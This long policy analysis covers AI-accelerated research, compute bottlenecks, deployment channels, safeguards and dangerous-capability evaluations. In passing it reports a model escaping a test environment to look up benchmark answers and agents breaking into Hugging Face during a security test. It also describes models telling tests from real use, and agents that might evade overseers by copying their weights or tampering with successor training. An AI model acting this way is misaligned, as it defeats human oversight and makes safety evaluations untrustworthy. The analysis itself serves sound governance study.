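Research compute is the compute a company uses for experiments, most of which never become part of a released model. It is separate from C. If labour increases tenfold and research compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5. If both increase tenfold, so does the speed of progress.

This formula makes an assumption about how easily one input can stand in for the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If σ is above 1, clever researchers can largely make up for a lack of chips, for instance by learning as much from smaller experiments. If it is below 1, untested ideas pile up while researchers wait for chips. At 0, extra labour without extra compute achieves nothing. Greenblatt's formula sets σ at exactly 1. A more general version, with equal weights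 for compute K and labour L, is

F = (½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Holding compute fixed and adding labour gives very different results depending on σ:

| σ | Research speed with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |

At 0.5, even unlimited labour can't do more than double the pace.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The price of compute fell sharply relative to wages over that period. If compute and labour are easy to substitute for each other, the companies should have moved heavily towards compute as it got cheaper. In the baseline model they did, with an estimated σ of 2.58. At that value, a company uses about six times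 as much compute per employee when labour becomes twice as expensive relative to compute.

Whitfill and Wu then measured compute as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading model, instead of the number of operations. They did this because a realistic test of a new idea takes more operations as leading models grow. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. On this definition σ is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically no different from zero. Depending on the definition of compute, data from the same companies and years therefore suggest either that labour can easily replace compute or that it can't replace it at all.

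Neither figure deserves much confidence. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers don't separate researchers from salespeople. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute for most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run never changes. They warn that the near-zero estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

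Whitfill and Wu also worked out what follows if AI can do everything a human researcher does while the supply of chips stays fixed. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms, a loop called recursive self-improvement. If σ is above 1, progress can keep accelerating as long as new ideas don't become too hard to find. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips stops the acceleration unless each discovery makes the next one easier. But if discoveries did get easier in this way, human researchers could have set off runaway progress without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

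For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading companies to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that think 30 times faster. The researchers thought compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. In the equal-weight formula, this 900-fold increase in labour makes research 30 times faster if σ is 1, but not quite twice as fast if σ is 0.5.

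Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's view that no good estimate of this figure exists, but that in other industries a shortage of one input often limits what the others can produce. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives more weight to possible workarounds. It concludes that the first systems able to fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months, even on the same chips.

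### How much AI already speeds up research

In 2025, forecasters thought a large acceleration was unlikely to come soon. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports that experts gave a median 20 percent chance that by 2029 AI would triple the growth rate of effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave 8 percent.

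By November 2026, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised the team (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. Other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one employee thought hiring was the biggest factor.

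The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4. METR also relied on evidence that readers can't check, because Anthropic removed most of what the team found most informative, saying it could help competitors go faster. The claim that Anthropic has sped up is well supported, but outsiders mostly have to take the 80 percent figure on trust.

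The difference between slightly less and slightly more than double matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at double the earlier pace, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company said publicly that the factor was not yet 2. In the private version of the same report, it said the overall figure was plausibly already above 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

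OpenAI reports a similar change in how its staff work. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up only a tiny part of what the agents write. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. In a November follow-up, OpenAI still described the agents' performance as uneven.

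*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents' interactive hours at the company outnumbered employees' by 6 to 1 in August. Human attention has become the bottleneck, since even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce. Hiring managers now care more about judgement and autonomy and less about technical expertise and the ability to implement an idea. These changes fit the tacit-knowledge view, since agents now do much of the work that people can specify, while people decide what is worth doing. Anthropic is also hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, although many people acquire that judgement in junior jobs.

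Human bottlenecks of this kind can limit the whole process. If people must still do a tenth of the work and nothing can substitute for it, research can go at most ten times faster, however fast the agents are and even if people spend all their time on that tenth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a production function that separates improvements in efficiency, which give more AI labour from the same chips, from improvements in capability, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. Running a hundred times as many agents may help less than one new model that can take over a task that everyone was waiting for a person to do.

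### Does faster research still need more compute?

If software progress speeds up, a developer can build a more capable model without a larger training run. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's figure to estimate how much labour the speed-up would take. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment.

A simplified version of the calculation assumes that software and training compute each contributed half of past progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double:

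½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

If labour and research compute count equally in software progress, and research compute stays on its old path, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour (3²). Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9. She thinks the figure today may be about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their speed-up at about 12, but METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

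In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who also led the earlier study of compute-equivalent gains, takes the result as evidence against the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. He argues that if scarce chips held research back as much as those claims imply, extra labour could not have doubled the pace. The formula above partly supports him. With σ at 0.5, software progress could never triple on fixed compute. But if METR's lower figure of 1.3 is right, software progress had to speed up only 1.6 times, which is possible even at 0.5. Davidson still thinks that compute could become a bottleneck later, and that some algorithms may show their value only in larger training runs.

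His argument assumes that labour accelerated and compute did not, which Tadepalli disputes. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more research compute to test them. If labour and research compute grew by the same factor, labour would account for only 55 percent of the gain under Greenblatt's formula. Applying that share to METR's 80 percent gives AI labour about 44 percent, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share falls below half.

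The two accounts are partly compatible. Without faster researchers, Anthropic would have had less use for the extra chips, so AI could have caused the acceleration even if much of the gain came through additional compute. Tadepalli's account is more encouraging for a government that wants to slow such research, because under it the supply of chips still matters.

OpenAI's figures don't settle the question either, because its researchers ran a record number of experiments each in August, but the company's compute had also grown a great deal. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear. Demand for processors was high that month. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model, the number of processors allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers quickly moved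 work on other models onto the free processors, making up for about 85 percent of the drop.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists further inputs that might run short, including good data and the compute needed for training and for running the agents. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgement too.

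The state laws already cover Anthropic and OpenAI and would still cover them if progress sped up, but a fixed threshold would go out of date sooner. Suppose the compute needed for a given performance had been falling threefold a year, and software progress then ran three times as fast. The annual factor would become 3³, or 27, and the tenfold safety margin that Heim and Koessler suggest would last about eight months instead of two years. Smaller developers would feel the effect only once the new methods spread through publications, distillation or people changing jobs, but Anthropic and OpenAI would feel it immediately. At double the old pace, the three months between California's confidential summaries would contain as much progress as six months did before.

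A company could also double its research compute without changing the C of any model it trains. Outsiders could see such an increase if companies reported how they divide their chips between research, training and customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how it allocates compute, how much of its research is done by AI and how well people oversee the agents. Regular figures on research compute would also help show whether Davidson or Tadepalli is right.

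## Deployment, access and safeguards

Better training, longer running time and faster research make models more capable, but how much harm a model does also depends on who can use it and what stops them from misusing it. British and American government testers evaluated Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards institute. But K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions, according to TechInformed. A criminal without the testers' privileges might well get more help from K3, even though it is less capable.

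### Equal capability, unequal risk

A rough formula for deliberate misuse separates the parts:

successful attacks ≈ U × m × g × p

U is the number of people who can use the model, m is the share of them who try to use it in an attack, g is the share of those attempts that the safeguards let through, and p is the model's chance of success when it helps. Training compute is evidence only about p.

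Suppose ten million people can use each of two models, and one in 100,000 of them attempts an attack, so there are 100 attempts with each model. The first model's safeguards let through only 5 percent of attempts, and 60 percent of those succeed, so there are about 3 successful attacks. The second model has no safeguards, and 30 percent of attempts succeed, so there are about 30. These numbers are invented, and real attackers would change them by switching to whichever model served them best. If a good open-weight model is available, strict safeguards on a hosted model protect the public only to the extent that the hosted model is better.

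A developer can change g without changing p. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A developer can also give different people different versions, as the American companies did for the government testers.

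The channel through which people reach a model determines how much of this control lasts:

| Channel | Who runs the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| App or website | The developer | Refuse requests, close accounts, change the safeguards |
| Programming interface (API) | The developer, inside a customer's software | The same, though it may not see what the software does with the answers |
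| Another company's cloud | The cloud company | Whatever the contract allows |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough hardware | Very little after the download |
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and agents | Everything, but few outsiders can check |

The data, algorithms and compute framing leaves out accidents and models that act against instructions, risks that depend more on a model's tools and permissions. A model that can read a company's accounts may write a wrong report about them. If it can also make payments, the same mistake costs money. Permissions also need enforcing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 escaped from a closed test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

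Failures that are rare in any one conversation happen regularly when a system has enough users. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If each had one conversation a week and one conversation in a million went badly wrong, there would be 700 serious failures every week. At the same rate, a hospital that ran the same model for 200 doctors might never see one.

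Monitoring helps providers detect misuse that isn't apparent from any single request. One question about how a company's login page works is ordinary, but fifty about the same company, followed by a request for code that guesses passwords, are not. A provider can notice this pattern only if it keeps records of requests and links them to an account.

All of this depends on keeping the weights (the trained parameters) secure. K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up about 3 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could copy them in less than seven hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. If the developer limited outbound traffic from the system that holds the weights to a hundredth of that speed, copying would take about 28 days, and the security team would have far longer to notice.

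### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, on 23 October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the improvement over K3 to much more post-training compute, including for reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot planned to publish the weights, and before doing so it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and the reinforcement-learning environments. It kept general programming material, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the model with a similar version trained with the cyberattack material included.

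| Model | Score on Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. The effect looks smaller when compared with the progress since K3. Further training would have added 57.2 points without the cuts, and the cuts took back 9.5 of them, or about a sixth. Finding a flaw in a program largely depends on understanding programs, so a model trained to program very well probably learns much of the skill even without the material.

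Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Constantin takes "frontier" to mean the limit of what freely available models can do. By that standard the cuts made a difference, because the uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's open model on this test and the released version did not. But the standard depends on what competitors publish. If DeepSeek releases a stronger model, Moonshot can release one too and still say it has not extended the frontier.

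TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights went up on Hugging Face in early November. The two versions of K3.1 Pro probably took about the same number of operations to train, so a compute count could not tell them apart. This case differs from a change in access because a test of hacking ability could distinguish the two versions. Moonshot used data, one of the triad's three inputs, to alter p for one kind of task while leaving the model's general abilities largely intact.

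### Staged permission in Utah

In October 2026 a company called Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments to adults in Utah without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how the system works from photographs of the face and structured clinical data. It can choose only from treatments approved in advance, all of which go on the skin, and it does not handle severe acne. Physicians step back gradually:

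1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For a stage of 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. From then on, a physician reviews a sample once a week.

Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations. At that rate, a physician would change at most about 4 of the first 100 prescriptions, and no patient would receive the original version. Among the 500, up to about 20 prescriptions that a physician would have changed could reach patients before review, though the daily review should find them quickly. In the weekly stage, a physician finds only those in the sample. Disagreement between clinicians doesn't always mean an error. The wrong acne cream also rarely does lasting harm, which is presumably why the state was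 willing to start here.

The model can stay the same between these stages, but how much it may do before a person checks its work changes, and the state set those limits in a contract. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company may offer only the service it proposed, for twelve months, and any change needs written approval from all parties. The company's terms of service may not disclaim liability for physical harm caused by the system's outputs, and the company must give the state data for evaluation.

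Utah could write such a contract because prescribing already requires a licence, which the state can waive on conditions. But Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and that the system might count as a medical device needing federal review. Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about an earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

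The pilot is weak evidence against compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler never wanted training compute to govern ordinary uses like this one, and a medical regulator has no reason to care how much compute was used to train the model. But the pilot shows that a regulator can tie a model's permissions to its record in use. That is harder for hacking or AI research, where nobody needs a licence to start.

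### The channel in China's draft export controls

China's draft export controls, proposed on 16 October 2026 for 23 AI technologies, would treat the same model differently depending on how a foreign user reaches it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an API. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) adds that websites and mobile apps would also be exempt, according to an account affiliated with the state broadcaster. A bank in Brazil could therefore keep sending questions to a restricted model in China, but the controls would apply if it wanted to run the model on its own servers.

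The distinction depends on who controls the model. While the model stays in China, its developer can end the bank's access, and the Chinese government can order the developer to do so. After a transfer, neither can do much. Some of the proposed bans depend on a model's training data or purpose. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from agents that serve defence, core government affairs or critical information infrastructure. The draft would also ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware, according to AsiaOne.

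These rules protect China's technology and security, but they would do little to protect people from harm by foreign users of the API. The technology could also still leak, because a foreign company could distil a Chinese model from its API answers without deploying the model abroad.

Open weights are treated more leniently. AsiaOne reports that technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt, and that new open-source exports would be licensed through a simpler process. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly and license them for use overseas. Registration gives the government a chance to object before publication.

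### Who could keep the records

The companies that run AI models are the obvious candidates to apply rules about how the models are used. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed that the US government require cloud providers to identify customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks must identify account holders. Heim and others have since argued that providers could help a regulator by securing the hardware, keeping records, verifying what developers report, and cutting off those who break the rules. *Beyond Training* surveys this work and examines how far it carries over from training to inference.

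To bill its customers, a company that sells access through an API already has to track which account used which model, when, and for how many tokens. A law could require it to keep those records for a fixed period and show them to investigators after an incident. *Beyond Training* lists twenty mechanisms of this kind and sorts them into monitoring (recording what happens), verification (checking that a provider's account of it is true) and enforcement (blocking or limiting use). For fifteen of the twenty, at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially.

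That figure means only that the parts exist, but a billing log is not yet a record that a court could rely on. The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreeing with the first rating on five and giving the other two a rating one step more pessimistic.

Customers are harder to identify for inference than for training. A training run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B has one large customer who uses thousands of chips for weeks. Inference involves millions of small requests, many of them sent by software, and the company paying for them may be serving its own users. If a start-up sells a tutoring app built on someone else's model, the provider knows who the start-up is but not who the pupils are. The start-up would have to identify them, or at least pass on a label for each account so that the provider could block one pupil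 without blocking the whole app. Some researchers cited in *Beyond Training* would begin with voluntary guidance for such intermediaries and put the binding duties on the original developer.

The laws require very little of this. *Beyond Training* finds that Britain's emerging code of practice, like the American and European thresholds, does not address inference.

Incident reports can show which safeguards failed in practice, and the American state laws already require some. They would be more useful if companies described incidents in the same terms. *Supply chain* (Brackett 2026), an Atlantic Council brief, recommends a common classification of threats and a centre where companies and government share warnings, like those in other industries. It also notes that the United States dissolved its Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major computer security incidents. The office that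 receives a report of serious misuse may therefore have nobody to investigate it.

### Models that never leave the company

Internal deployment is the hardest case for rules about access. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

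Withholding a model removes most of the risk of misuse, because U falls from hundreds of millions of people to a few thousand employees. It does much less to reduce the risk from a model that acts against instructions. Inside the company, agents may have access to source code, training systems and model weights. An agent that evaded its overseers could copy its own weights or interfere with the training of its successor. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a security evaluation, before the question of selling them to customers arose. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

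Withholding a model also removes a source of evidence about its faults. When a company releases a model, outside researchers and millions of customers find faults and publish them. If the model stays internal, the people who notice a problem and those who decide whether to report it all work for the company.

A law that applies when a model goes on sale, as the EU's mostly does, gives a company worried about the law a reason to keep the model to itself and use it internally. There is some dispute about how far the EU's duties reach. *Beyond Training* cites a legal analysis concluding that the AI Act covers AI systems used internally, with only narrow exceptions. The paper adds that nobody has worked out what the duties would mean for inference inside a company.

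A compute threshold works well for withheld models because it covers them just as it covers released ones, and California's duties on internal use then apply. A trigger based on customers, revenue from the model or reported harm would miss them. But the threshold only brings the developer under the law. It doesn't distinguish a model that ten researchers are studying on an isolated machine from one that runs 100,000 agents with permission to change training code.

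To tell those apart, a regulator would need records of internal use, such as how many agents are running, what they are allowed to change and how often a monitor has stopped one. When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company could at least confirm how much computation it used. A developer that owns its data centres has no outside company that can confirm this, so the law would have to give someone else the right to check.

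### Privacy and open weights

Monitoring intrudes on privacy, and more so for inference than for training. Training records concern one company's project, while records of what people ask a chatbot can reveal an illness or a plan to leave a job. An investigator looking for one attacker might read thousands of innocent conversations. *Beyond Training* treats this loss of privacy as a limit on what regulators can realistically do, since monitoring technology is well ahead of the law on it.

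Providers could protect more of their customers' privacy by keeping only account details and token counts, and storing the text only when an automatic filter flags it. Utah's agreement with Nolla makes a similar compromise by requiring the company to remove patients' identities from individual records before outside evaluators see them. Storing less text weakens the monitoring, because ten million tokens used on a proof in number theory look the same in a billing record as ten million used on breaking into a bank. But heavy monitoring might drive customers who want confidentiality to open-weight models, whether their reasons are good or bad.

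A provider's safeguards don't apply to a model that someone runs on their own machines. K3.1 Pro's size makes this less of a problem. At one byte per parameter, a model of K3's size needs at least 38 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it, so most people who want to use it will rent the chips or pay a company that hosts the model. Those companies can identify customers and keep records, just as Moonshot could. But a wealthy criminal group or a government can buy the hardware, and developers keep finding ways to fit similar abilities into smaller models. Brackett wants risk frameworks to cover the whole life of a model, including later fine-tuning and maintenance, instead of concentrating on its release. For open weights, that would require cooperation from hosts and users whom the developer may not know.

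Open weights give supporters of rules on development a good argument against regulating only use. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls every copy and can't recall them. Any data filtering, testing or delay therefore has to come before publication. Rules that apply only once people are using the model come too late to require these steps.

The reply is strongest for abilities that could cause a disaster the first time someone misuses them, and weaker for those that would benefit many people. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that nobody else examines. Blocking a release would deny the model to these defenders too. Many start-ups may also rely on such models. Brackett quotes a venture capital firm's estimate that, of the start-ups it sees using open-source models, about 80 percent use Chinese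 ones.

The reply shows that the rule should apply before publication, but not that it should count operations. A law could attach duties to publishing weights regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. Moonshot's decision about K3.1 Pro relied on hacking scores rather than training compute. The company had scores for versions with and without the cuts before it published the weights.

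## Evaluations as a trigger and as a duty

Moonshot could measure what its cuts did to K3.1 Pro only because it had a test of hacking ability. Such a test, called an evaluation, measures the ability that data, algorithms, compute and everything else have produced, without adding to it. Unlike scaffolding and skilled people, evaluations are missing from the triad because they are not inputs. They matter here because a good enough measurement could correct a count of operations, or even replace it.

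### From a feared harm to a score

A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether a model could help to cause a particular kind of serious harm. Suppose the fear is that a criminal with little training could use a model to break into a company's network. Evaluators would work roughly like this:

1. They divide the attack into steps and work out which ones stop the criminal today. A model that helps only with the easy steps adds little danger.
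2. They build tasks that stand in for the hard steps, such as the simulated company network in Kimi K3's test. For weapons, they often need harmless substitutes, because the real task would itself be dangerous.
3. They try to bring out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. They get around its refusals, give it tools, rewrite the instructions, allow long reasoning and many attempts, and sometimes fine-tune it on similar tasks.
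4. They run each task several times and score the results, with a program if possible and with experts if not.
5. They compare the score with a level they chose beforehand. A model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards, or stays unreleased.

A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows much less. Suppose a model fails all 60 of its attempts. If its true chance of success were 1 percent per attempt, it would still fail 60 times in a row more than half the time:

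0.99^60 ≈ 0.55

Sixty failures are good evidence against a success rate of 10 percent, but a patient attacker who can check the answers can succeed with a much lower rate.

A score also holds only for the combination of model, scaffold and inference budget that the evaluators used. A test of AlphaGo Zero's network without its search software would have given a rating more than 2,000 points too low. Bengio and colleagues report that red-teaming results also depend on who is in the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they make and whether the model has tools. Heim and Koessler want developers to test the improved model that people will use, then retest periodically and with each new model family, but not for every minor version.

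### Testing after the trigger, or as the trigger

A law can require the companies it already covers to evaluate their models, as the EU AI Act does for models with systemic risk. If a company runs a poor test, it remains covered, and the regulator can demand a better one. A law can also use test results to decide whether a model is covered. The EU AI Act allows this too, since the Commission may consider benchmark results when it designates a model as having systemic risk.

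If a test result triggers a law, somebody has to run the test before anyone knows whether the law applies, a difficulty that an operation count avoids. Somebody therefore needs a duty or a reason to test models that are not yet covered. A legislature could require every developer to test, pay a public body to do it, or rely on voluntary testing.

President Trump chose voluntary evaluations in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and the definition does not depend on training compute. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If the model qualifies, the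 developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order includes a statement that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

This trigger could cover a small model that is very good at hacking, which SB 1047 could cover only if the model came from a large one. But the trigger imposes no duty, so a developer can decline to take part. Large companies have been willing. A month before the order, Google, Microsoft and others had agreed to give the government access, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. A start-up that has no government contracts and wants to publish its weights next week may not be as willing. The rules are also hard for outsiders to examine. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by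 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Compute first, tests second

Heim and Koessler argue for compute as a first filter and capability tests as a second because the burden of a requirement should match the quality of the metric that triggers it. Training compute is easy to measure but crude, so it should trigger only duties that are light or that the regulator can later lift. Capability tests are harder to do well but closer to risk, so the more burdensome safeguards should depend on them. The EU already regulates online platforms in a similar way. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their systemic risks, although a user count does not measure harm.

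An invented example shows what the two stages can achieve. Developers produce 200 models in a year, and 10 of them are dangerous. The compute threshold selects 20 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the threshold | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Under the threshold | 2 | 178 | 180 |
| All models | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Now suppose the regulator has perfect tests and runs them on the 20 selected models. The tests clear the 12 false alarms and confirm the 8 dangerous models. Before testing, only 40 percent of the models under suspicion were dangerous, and afterwards all of them are. But the other 2 dangerous models are still on the market, because nobody tested them. In general,

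share of dangerous models found = share over the threshold × share that the tests catch

If the first stage flags 80 percent of dangerous models and the tests are perfect, the two stages together catch 0.8 × 1, or 80 percent. If the tests catch only three-quarters of the dangerous models they examine, the share falls to 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percent. The second stage can clear harmless models that the first stage flagged, but it can't catch dangerous models that the first stage missed, and imperfect tests add more misses.

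The same example shows why a regulator might accept those misses. If a thorough evaluation takes one team ten weeks, four teams can test 20 models in a year, but testing all 200 would take 40 teams. If the tests also wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless models, testing all 200 would produce nine or ten false alarms on average, compared with fewer than one from testing only the 20.

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a high threshold can miss risky models, and they offer two partial answers. Rules that don't depend on compute, such as those for particular applications, can cover some of the models it misses. Tests on the largest models also give governments an idea of what is coming. If a model trained with 10^26 operations turns out to be dangerous this year, models trained with less compute may well be dangerous soon, and the regulator can lower the threshold before they arrive. In the example,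 a lower threshold might select 60 models and include all 10 dangerous ones. That would triple the testing to find 2 more dangerous models, which could be worthwhile if either of them could help to start an epidemic.

The early warning is useful only if someone acts on it in time. Open-weight models match the hacking ability of the best closed models after just over six months. The European Commission might be able to act within that time, but California, New York and Illinois would each need a new law.

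### What companies promise to test

In the American states, the second stage depends mostly on the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

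Several criteria concern the way companies test for dangerous capabilities:

| Criterion | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Explains why its elicitation is thorough enough | OpenAI, 90% | Five scored 0% |
| Says how often it will test | Anthropic, 100% | Seven scored 10% or less |
| Considers how post-training improvements affect the results | Anthropic and Microsoft, 50% | Seven scored 10% or less |
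| Has outsiders review its test methods | No company above 25% | |
| Lets outsiders repeat its tests | Anthropic, 50% | OpenAI, 25% |
| Promises not to interfere with outsiders' findings | All 12 scored 0% | |

The post-training scores are the most relevant to the complaint about inputs. Seven of the 12 companies wrote little or nothing about how fine-tuning, scaffolding and similar methods could make a model more capable than it was when they tested it. So at the end of 2025, a law that relied on frameworks to cover these methods was relying on documents that mostly didn't mention them. Among the companies with better frameworks, Anthropic took account of widely available improvements, and Microsoft promised to repeat its tests at least every six months to keep up with fine-tuning and tools.

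How a company schedules its tests matters for the same reason. Anthropic set two triggers for a new round of tests, a fixed interval and an amount of growth in compute. Without the fixed interval, a post-training improvement that used little compute might never have led to a new test. Naver, a South Korean company, planned to test every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance, whichever came first.

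These scores measure written commitments, and a company may test more or less carefully than it promises. Stelling and colleagues also checked whether a commitment was present more than how good it was, and another team might have chosen stricter or more lenient criteria. Still, written commitments matter because a state can enforce them. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

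The frameworks also set the levels at which a company must act, and most of these are vague. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or less for numerical capability thresholds. A typical framework refers to "meaningful uplift", help that makes a real difference to an attacker, without defining how much difference is meaningful. OpenAI set a more exact threshold for AI that improves AI, which is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Numerical thresholds leave less room for dispute, but people can still disagree about whether one has been met, as METR found when it tried to establish whether Anthropic's progress had doubled.

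Anthropic and OpenAI also reserved the right to judge their safeguards against what competitors do. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous model without them, because its own model would then add little risk. This may be reasonable for one company deciding alone, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one can set the standard for all of them.

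### When a model recognises the test

Even a company with an excellent framework needs reliable tests before release. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that such testing had become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Kimi K3 exploited a loophole when it left its test environment and looked up the answers.

In a 2025 study, Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for human readers. Both did better on transcripts of agents than on transcripts of chats. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a benchmark on the same subject.

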